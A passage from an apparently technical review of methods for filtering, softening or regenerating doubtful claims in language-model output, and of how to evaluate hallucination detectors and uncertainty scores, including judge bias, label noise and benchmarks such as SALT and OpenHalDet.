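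They tested this on biographies grouped by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. A single threshold gave different error rates for famous and obscure people, while their method kept the error rate close to the target in every group by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. However, a response in this test could contain up to three false claims and still count as a success, because the available scores were too weak to give a useful guarantee of no false claims.

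Rubashevskii and colleagues use a small neural network instead of groups. It takes a numerical representation of the prompt and predicts how much uncertainty the filter can safely allow. The filter divides each claim's uncertainty by this prediction and compares the result with one calibrated threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the network predicts 0.2 for a question about a landmark and 0.4 for one about an invention. The filter then keeps claims with an uncertainty of up to 0.18 for the landmark and 0.36 for the invention. The network learns from a separate set of responses, so the average guarantee holds even if its predictions are poor.

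The table shows how far the share of error-free responses was from the 80% target, in percentage points, averaged over the eight categories.

| Method | Needs to know the category? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | No | 3.60 | 6.45 |
| Threshold adapted to the prompt | No | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Cherian and colleagues' method | Yes | 1.63 | 2.12 |
| One threshold per category | Yes | 0.33 | 0.50 |

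Adapting the threshold made the error rate more even but didn't keep more text overall. With Mistral, the adapted filter deleted 82.0% of the correct claims and the single threshold 82.2%. Both kept about four claims per response. The adapted filter was stricter on landmarks and more lenient on inventions, and its results varied more between random splits.

### Weaker promises that keep more text

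Cherian and colleagues also work in the reverse order, first choosing how much text to keep and then reporting how reliable it is. In their example, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required deleting almost the entire answer, but almost all of it could be kept with a 63% guarantee.

The method learns which level would keep about 70% of the claims in a given response, then calibrates the stated probability that the filtered response contains no false claim. For instance, 70% to 80% of the answers with a stated probability in that range should contain no false claim. On medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. Reporting these probabilities discloses the filter's limits, but a patient may not know what to do with an answer that has a 37% chance of containing a false claim.

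Another option is to limit the average share of false claims instead of requiring every claim to be correct. As in question answering, a stricter threshold can raise this share, because it may delete a correct claim and keep a wrong one. To avoid this, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the strictest threshold and relax it only as long as every threshold so far has passed. On medical questions, their method stayed closer to the limit and kept more of the correct claims than existing methods did.

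### When the calibration data don't match

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when new responses differ from those used for calibration. They gave the models a reference text with each prompt. For biographies, this was the person's Wikipedia page, so the task was close to summarisation.

The first test compared two calibration sets for filtering responses by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One came from the same model, and the other consisted of 50 hand-labelled examples of GPT-4's output from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free responses could fall below the target, especially a strict one, and it fell far below on maths problems. A language model labelled the test claims, so some of the difference may come from labelling standards.

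Some entailment-based scores still met the target, but only by deleting many more correct claims. The same scores behaved differently with two other small models, so a developer can't assume that a score that still meets the target after one change of model will do so after another.

In the second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test responses with false ones. A language model wrote the false claims and kept only those it judged it might have produced itself. The share of error-free responses dropped sharply as the proportion of false claims rose. The test was deliberately hard, since ordinary errors aren't selected for being convincing.

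They then added similar false claims to the calibration data. When 25% of the test claims were false replacements, calibrating with 10% false replacements left the filter far below its target. Calibrating with 25% brought it back to the target but produced many more empty responses, so preparing for the worst case removes much of the text that the filter was meant to keep.

The study also found that an entailment model that read the whole reference text scored claims for such a filter at least as well as large language models did, and used less than a hundredth of the computation. Using a larger language model as the scorer didn't reliably help.

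### Choosing among complete responses

Deletion can leave a text that no longer reads well or answers the question. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, keep responses whole and choose among them:

1. Sample 20 responses to the prompt.
2. Score each claim on the assumption that the claims before it are correct, and multiply the scores to get one score for the response.
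3. Discard the responses that score below a calibrated threshold.
4. Pick at random from the remaining responses and a fixed option to abstain.

The fixed option ensures that the system always has a safe choice. If p is the share of responses that pass, and β is the initial weight of abstaining, then

P(abstain) = β / (β + (1 − β)p).

With β = 0.1, the system abstains 10% of the time if all 20 responses pass, 36% of the time if four pass, and always if none do. Calibration limits the chance, averaged over prompts, that a randomly chosen response contains a false claim. Abstentions count as correct here too.

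Emmenegger and colleagues compared this with Mohri and Hashimoto's deletion method on biographies and maths problems. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write the responses and GPT-5.4 to judge how useful the results were. Both methods met their targets.

On maths, deletion often left the solution incomplete once the target reached 60%. When the system chose whole responses instead and didn't abstain, its solutions were more often complete at stricter targets.

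The results on biographies were mixed. At strict targets, GPT-5.4 rated the chosen biographies as more complete and helpful than the shortened ones, but only when abstentions were excluded. With abstentions included, deletion scored higher, so the judge rated a heavily cut biography above "I don't know". The chosen biographies were also slightly more likely to contain an error than the shortened ones. If all 20 samples contain errors, choosing among them can't produce a correct biography, but deletion can still keep a few correct facts.

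Multiplying the claim scores could also favour short responses, as multiplying word probabilities does. Generating 20 responses per prompt adds work, both in use and when labelling the calibration set.

### Making a claim less specific

In the earlier example, some samples gave Edith Marlow's birth year as 1931 and another gave 1934. Deleting the date would also remove what the samples agree on, that Marlow was born in the 1930s. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes keeping such information by replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones, a method it calls selective abstraction.

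The system splits a response into claims and has the model state its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly general versions and gives a confidence for each of those. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, then has the model rewrite the text. Here is an invented series:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Marlow was born on 4 May 1931. | 0.35 |
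| Marlow was born in 1931. | 0.55 |
| Marlow was born in the 1930s. | 0.88 |
| Marlow was born in the twentieth century. | 0.98 |
| (no claim) | – |

With a threshold of 0.85, the text will say "in the 1930s". If a specific version is true, every more general version is also true.

To compare this with deletion, one needs to measure how much information a vague claim keeps. Goren and colleagues use

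I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that kind).

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Softening the first claim to the second keeps about 70% of its information, while deleting it keeps none.

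One study compared selective abstraction with deletion in five models, using biographies and LongFact's questions about many topics. For each method, the study plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information kept and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Compared with deletion, selective abstraction reduced this area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The largest reduction, 36%, was for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

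Most of this improvement probably comes from softening in general. Selective abstraction reduced the area by only 7% to 8% on average compared with letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a series of versions to choose from. When the model was asked to write at a suitable level of detail from the start, the share of unsupported claims was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than with selective abstraction at the same level of information.

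Goren and colleagues also calibrate the confidence threshold to limit the share of wrong claims. This share averaged close to the target but varied between test runs. In principle, softening could also have a guarantee for whole responses, because Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem covers any series of revisions that ends in abstention. This guarantee would need more labels, since annotators would have to check the softened versions too.

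Softening still depends on the model's confidence, so a misconception that the model is sure of stays in its most specific form.

### Writing doubtful parts again

A model can also replace a doubtful passage while keeping the rest. *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) does this for multi-step reasoning. A reward model scores the quality of attempts and identifies the borderline ones. Many of these begin well and get worse in later steps, so the method keeps the good beginning and regenerates the weak part.

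Repeating only the failed steps of a solution can save work. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and a perfect checker finds the mistakes. Repeating only the failed steps produces a correct solution in about 11 steps on average, compared with about 29 when starting again after every failed solution.

Real checkers make mistakes, and each rewrite gives another wrong version a chance to pass. If a wrong version has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten independent wrong versions will pass about 40% of the time. A threshold calibrated on first attempts is therefore not calibrated for rewritten text. The developer has to run the whole procedure, including the rewriting, on the calibration inputs and label the final outputs.

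*Only Say What You Know* has the model choose what to include before it writes its final text. The model first reasons about the question and judges how reliable each step is, then writes a long answer using only the reliable content. Because nothing is cut from a finished text, there are no gaps to repair.

### Which repair suits which text

Deletion and softening work best on biographies and similar factual texts, because many of their claims can stand alone. But the remaining claims still have to make sense together. GPT-4 wrote that the para-athlete Sharad Kumar had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. Mohri and Hashimoto's filtered version said that he pursued sport "despite his condition" but no longer named the condition. Their proof assumes that merging the remaining claims into a text neither adds nor removes claims, so a system should check the merged text again.

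Deleting a sentence from a summary can make the rest misleading. For example, a summary might say, "Norbridge council approved the library. A court suspended the decision in May." If the checker wrongly rejects the second sentence, only the first remains. The source supports it, but readers will think the library is going ahead. A faithfulness check can't detect this, so a system that deletes sentences should then check for important omissions. Where a missing fact could do harm, as in medical records, it is safer to keep the doubtful sentence, flag it, and show the relevant source passage next to it.

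Softening can work well in summaries when the source supports a weaker claim. "The council voted unanimously to build a library" can become "The council voted to build a library", and an entailment check can confirm that the article supports the new sentence. Nobody has shown how much this helps. Goren and colleagues tested only factual writing without a source document, and they note that summarisation needs its own measures of error and retained information.

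Deletion is a poor choice for translations because leaving out any content from a correct source is an omission. Softening also loses information. If "platform 3" becomes "a platform", the translation no longer entails the source. The system can instead translate the sentence again, which often worked in Guerreiro and colleagues' test. If the new version also fails the check, the system should flag the doubtful words for a human translator.

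Explanations and proofs are difficult to shorten because later steps depend on earlier ones. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's maths problems, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i. It evaluated one of them wrongly, and the filter removed that step. The remaining steps were correct and may help a student, but they don't answer the question because the user still has to work out one power.

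A filter that scores each step separately could also delete a faulty step and keep a conclusion that relies on it. To prevent this, the system has to record which steps depend on which and remove a faulty step along with those that depend on it, or regenerate the solution from the first doubtful step.

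## Measuring whether the system works

A selective generator's score may fail to separate wrong outputs from correct ones. Its threshold may let through more errors than the user allowed, or stay within the limit only by withholding almost everything. The returned text may be correct but say too little to be useful. Each of these failures needs its own measurement, as three invented systems illustrate. Each system handles 1,000 summaries, 200 of them wrong, and at most 5% of the summaries it returns are allowed to be wrong.

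| System | AUROC | Returned | Wrong among those returned | FDR | Key facts in a returned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 872 | 100 | 11.5% | 4 of 5 |
| B | 0.70 | 80 | 4 | 5.0% | 4 of 5 |
| C | 0.90 | 654 | 30 | 4.6% | 1 of 5 |

System A has a good score but far too low a threshold. System B meets the limit by withholding 92% of its summaries. System C meets it with reasonable coverage, but its summaries leave out most of the important content. Comparing AUROC alone would rank A and C equally, and comparing error rates alone would not reveal the faults of B or C.

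### Does the score rank errors well?

AUROC and PRR measure ranking without depending on a threshold, so they suit comparisons of scores before the developer has chosen a threshold. For claims within longer texts, AUROC can be calculated in two ways. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) distinguishes macro-AUROC, which pools the claims from all texts, from micro-AUROC, which compares only claims from the same text.

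The difference can be large. Suppose an easy biography has nine correct claims and one wrong one, all scored 0.9, and a hard biography has one correct claim and nine wrong ones, all scored 0.3. Pooling the claims gives an AUROC of 0.90, because most correct claims come from the easy biography. Within each biography the AUROC is 0.5, because all its claims have the same score. Such a score could help to decide which biography to withhold, but not which sentence to delete.

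If the system shows users a probability, the numbers themselves have to be right as well as their order. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups outputs with similar confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (nⱼ/N) |accuracyⱼ − confidenceⱼ|,

where nⱼ is the number of outputs in group j and N is the total. If 60 claims have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, while 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A low ECE doesn't imply a useful ranking. These claims are 72% correct overall, so a score that gave every claim 0.72 would have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

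### Does the system meet its error limit?

The evaluator can judge whether the system works from its false discovery rate (FDR) and coverage at the chosen threshold, if both are measured on outputs that weren't used to choose the threshold. Estimates from the test set also have sampling error. If 3 of 100 returned test outputs are wrong, the observed FDR is 3%, but the binomial upper bound with 95% confidence is about 7.6%, so the test can't confirm that the system meets a 5% limit.

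A curve of error rate against coverage is worth publishing alongside the single threshold, because other users will want different error limits. AUROC can't replace the curve because it averages over the whole range of scores, whereas a system with a strict limit uses only the top of the range. Two scoring methods with the same AUROC can therefore allow quite different coverage at a 5% error limit.

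Researchers often test a guaranteed limit on the error rate by splitting the data at random many times. If the limit holds with 98% confidence, like that of Lee and colleagues, they should count the splits in which the error rate exceeds it. If the limit holds only on average, they should average the error rates across splits instead, because half the splits can exceed the limit even when the average equals it.

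### Is the returned text still informative?

There is no standard measure for this. Candidates from earlier sections include the share of important source sentences that a summary keeps, the number of supported claims in a long text, and the information measure that Goren and colleagues use for softened claims. It helps to count withheld texts as zero and average over all inputs. By that calculation, System A delivers about 70% of the key facts, System C 13% and System B 6%. The comparison shows how much content B and C lose, but it isn't a reason to recommend A, because too many of A's summaries contain errors.

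Hedged errors, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1931", complicate both the error rate and the ranking. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged hedged errors more often than confident ones. A detector can therefore get a good AUROC on data that mixes the two largely by finding errors that the reader could already see. Of 24 researchers who had published on hallucination and answered a survey, 23 said that hedged and confident errors should be separated, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

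### Rankings that change with the quality measure

All these figures depend on labels that mark each output as correct or wrong, or on a graded measure of quality. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the choice of measure matters for summaries. It paired 14 uncertainty scores with 31 measures of relevance, consistency, coherence, fluency and overall quality. The summaries came from Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and the older model BART, and the three datasets contained emails, BBC articles and dialogues.

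The ranking of the scores depended on the measure. The table gives PRR for four scores on Llama 2's email summaries. UniEval is a trained evaluator, and all the measures except ROUGE-L are meant to assess consistency.

| Quality measure | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Distance from training data | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap with a reference) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
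| SummaC | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| UniEval | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, comparing with the source | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| GPT-3.5, comparing with a reference | −0.25 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

P(True) is the best of the four scores when summaries are evaluated with SummaC and the worst with UniEval, although both metrics are meant to measure the same property. Sequence probability does better than random when GPT-3.5 compares each summary with the source, but much worse than random when GPT-3.5 compares it with a reference summary. This supports the earlier explanation for the conflicting XSum results in LM-Polygraph and *CoCoA*, which also differed in what they compared summaries with.

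He and colleagues recommend using several measures that don't correlate with each other. This shows when a result depends on the choice of measure, but averaging all 31 would mix faithfulness with fluency, so the average wouldn't measure either on its own. A developer who wants faithful summaries should decide in advance on a measure that compares the summary with its source, and use other measures of faithfulness to check that the result holds.

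On 100 dialogue summaries that people had annotated for seven kinds of error, some scores ranked differently than they did with automatic measures, and few had a positive PRR across the error types. The sample is small and the experiments ran only once, so these results are better evidence against trusting the automatic rankings than for any particular replacement.

### How a favourable measure can lift a method

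If rankings depend on the correctness measure, a researcher can choose one that favours a new method, perhaps without meaning to. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how much this choice could improve a method's ranking on question answering. They counted how often each uncertainty score ranked in the top three, first averaging several language-model judges, and then using whichever correctness measure favoured that score most.

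| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Even answer length, which involves no assessment of the content, looked like a leading method more than half the time with a suitable measure.

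Whether mistakes in the labels change a ranking depends on their pattern. If each label is wrong with the same probability p, regardless of the output, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

With p = 10%, a true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 and one of 0.70 falls to 0.66, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same.

This formula is exact when half the outputs are wrong, but random labelling mistakes lower the measured AUROC much more when few outputs are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and a judge mislabels 10% of the wrong summaries and 10% of the correct ones. It marks 45 wrong summaries and 95 correct ones as wrong, so about two thirds of the apparent errors are false alarms. A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.59. A developer with a good summariser therefore needs more accurate labels than one with a bad summariser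 to see whether the detector works.

One remedy is to repeat the evaluation with several judges and prompts, compute an AUROC from each set of labels, and average the AUROCs. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate reached up to 0.04, which is as large as many published differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

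Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. Ielanskyi and colleagues also used a task in which the model had to write text that met set requirements, which a program could check exactly. Two texts could meet the requirements and have entirely different meanings. Judges that compared the output with a reference mostly failed to reproduce the exact ranking of the scores, and only the largest judges with a prompt adapted to the task came close. The same problem arises when two summaries cover different facts, so the instructions to the judges probably matter more than the number of judges.

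### Two kinds of judge error

A judge can mark a correct output as wrong or a wrong output as correct. The effect of either error on a score depends on how much confidence the score assigned to that output, as Ilia and Aziz (2026) show in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*.

| Judge's mistake | The score was confident | The score was doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a correct output as wrong | Undeserved penalty | Undeserved credit |
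| Marks a wrong output as correct | Undeserved credit | Undeserved penalty |

A good score usually assigns high confidence to correct outputs and low confidence to wrong ones, so most of the judge's labelling mistakes lower its measured performance. For a score unrelated to correctness, these mistakes raise measured performance about as much as they lower it. Label mistakes therefore tend to hurt the best scores most.

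Ilia and Aziz tested this with 300 questions, four small models and seven uncertainty scores. People labelled the answers, and the researchers then replaced these labels with those of various automatic judges. They called a judge good if its F1 against the human labels was above 0.7 and bad if it was below 0.3. These are the results for two models on trivia questions:

| Model and score | AUROC with human labels | Average change with good judges | Average change with bad judges |
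|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, best score (stated confidence) | 0.92 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama 8B, worst score (semantic confidence) | 0.69 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 7B, best score (semantic confidence) | 0.82 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 7B, worst score (entropy) | 0.67 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

Semantic confidence is the share of samples that don't contradict the answer. For Qwen 7B, bad judges moved entropy from last place to an average rank of 1.3, while the score that was actually best fell to 6.3. In the three settings where a probability score was best, however, bad judges raised its AUROC, possibly because the judge and the score both favoured short answers.

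A high F1 doesn't make a judge safe to use for comparing confidence scores. Judges with nearly the same F1 ranked the scores noticeably differently, even when their F1 was between 0.8 and 0.9. On the trivia questions with Llama 8B, a word-overlap measure and GPT-5.4 mini were both among the best judges, but the word-overlap measure appeared less fair to stated confidence, and GPT-5.4 mini seemed less fair to sequence probability.

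A judge is best tested inside the evaluation where it will be used. The evaluator has people label a sample, ranks the scores by AUROC using the human labels and again using the judge's labels, and compares the two rankings. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automatic judging, but only 14 of those did even the simpler check of comparing the judge with people. Their own experiments cover only short answers, but judging a long summary is at least as hard, so there is no reason to expect the problem to be smaller there.

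### When the score and the label share a bias

Judge errors are most misleading when they correlate with the uncertainty score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) that any factor that affects both the uncertainty score and the errors in the labels biases the AUROC, and that more data doesn't correct the bias.

Length is their main example. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Only one of the answer's six words appears in the reference, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.29. With the common cut-off of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong. Sequence probability also falls with each extra word, so it rates the long answer as doubtful, and the evaluation wrongly counts that low rating as a detected error.

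Santilli and colleagues compared seven correctness measures on question answering, using four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty scores. Answer length alone was competitive when correctness labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when they came from language-model judges. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and labels from the language-model judges and AlignScore matched theirs most closely.

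A length-only baseline is useful for judging a detector. It takes almost no compute, and if it does nearly as well as a sophisticated detector, either the labels are biased toward short outputs or length really does predict quality on that task. A sample of human labels can show which explanation is right.

When an uncertainty score and a quality measure share a method, the problem is harder to spot than when they share a preference for length. Suppose an NLI model doesn't classify "approved the library" and "gave the library the go-ahead" as equivalent. If samples use both phrases, an entailment-based uncertainty score will count them as disagreement and rate the summary as doubtful. An entailment-based quality measure that compares the same summary with the source may give it a low score for the same reason. The shared error then looks like successful detection. DegMat's high PRR in LM-Polygraph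 when AlignScore measures quality may be an example.

Santilli and colleagues warn about the same risk when one language model both estimates uncertainty and judges the answers, although the judge's low error rate should limit the effect. Using a judge from a different model family should help, but two families can still share a bias towards certain styles or vocabulary.

### Human labels and tasks with one answer

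Human labels remain the standard that the other methods need. They should come with a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study agreed on 96% of sentences, but two people marking as many errors at random would agree on 92%. Their κ is therefore only 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators of Ilia and Aziz's short answers reached a κ of 0.88 on trivia and 0.75 on ambiguous questions. No detector can be shown to be more accurate than the labels used to test it, so a low κ limits what can be proved about the detector.

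Another way to avoid doubtful labels is to use tasks with only one correct answer. Amit and colleagues built SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), which generates problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and code, along with a fixed form of translation. A program has the full answer in advance and checks the model's output against it by exact match. In a matrix multiplication, for instance, each number in the result is a unit with its own label. If the correct entry is 135, both 13 and −135 count as wrong. Since the program can keep generating new problems, models can't have memorised the answers.

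SALT's main results cover more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and over 50,000 units. The models' confidence ranked whole lines fairly well but often failed to separate correct from incorrect units within them. So a model's confidence may show that a row of the matrix is doubtful without showing which number is wrong. Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence a worse guide to the remaining errors. Mistakes early in an output made later ones more likely.

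These results are free of judge error, but SALT leaves out the main difficulty with summaries and ordinary translations, which is that many different outputs can be correct. Its tasks have only one correct output, so it can't show whether a score penalises harmless variety. It also concentrates on scores based on word probabilities and on stated confidence. The scores were weak at ranking small units, which is a warning for anyone who plans to delete single claims, but this has yet to be tested in prose.

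### A benchmark across several tasks

Broad benchmarks, by contrast, have more realistic tasks but less certain labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the same outputs from 17 datasets, including question answering, summarisation, mathematics, code and tool use. For the full comparison, four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated the outputs.

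The detectors did much worse on summaries than on question answering. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT checks whether other samples contradict the output, and the last three detectors are classifiers trained on the model's internal states.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 |
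| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MIND | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| PRISM | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The lowest AUROCs may be due to chance alone. Li and colleagues appear to choose each score's direction on the test data, reversing any score that ranks outputs backwards, and none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. The XSum test had 200 summaries for the one model with a published sample size. If half were hallucinated, random scores treated this way would have an average AUROC of about 0.53, the same as stated confidence and semantic entropy.

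The small test set also makes the ranking of the detectors uncertain. For Llama 3.2 3B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.70 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.77) and perplexity scored 0.58 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.66).

Some of the poor results may come from the labels. GPT-4o-mini assigned them by comparing each output with reference answers, and Li and colleagues describe them as scalable but not certified by people. XSum's references are a poor standard because most contain unsupported content, and a faithful summary may cover facts the reference omits. The three trained classifiers also learned from GPT-4o-mini's labels and were tested against labels from the same model, so part of their lead may come from predicting its labelling biases.

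OpenHalDet has no translation task. Its multilingual test consists of multiple-choice reading questions, so its results don't show how well a detector works on translations. HalOmi's human-labelled translations are still the better test for that, although they come from a small model dedicated to translation.

The benchmark also measures running time, which published comparisons often omit. On one GPU, with Llama 3.2 3B and up to 100 examples, perplexity took about 4.5 seconds, while most methods that needed five extra samples took over 430 seconds. SAR needs the same samples but is listed at 5 seconds, probably because it reused stored ones. Running times are comparable only if they include everything the detector needs.

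### What to report

An evaluation of a selective generator should give readers the following:

- **Definition:** what counts as correct, which text the output is compared with, and how unsupported but true content counts.
- **Data:** how the test inputs were chosen, the share of outputs that are wrong, and the model version, prompt and sampling settings.
- **Labels:** who or what assigned them, with kappa for human labellers. For an automatic judge, include the ranking of the scores under both human and automatic labels.
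- **Independence:** any model, training data or method that the score shares with the labels.
- **Ranking:** AUROC or PRR for each task separately, with an interval and a length-only baseline. For claims, give the figure within texts as well as the pooled one.
- **Error and coverage:** both at the chosen threshold, on separate test data, with an upper bound on the error rate. Exclude empty responses from the returned outputs.
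- **Information:** how much important content users receive, counting withheld outputs as zero.
- **Hedging:** confident errors and openly uncertain ones as separate figures.
- **Cost:** the time or computation per output, including extra samples and searches.
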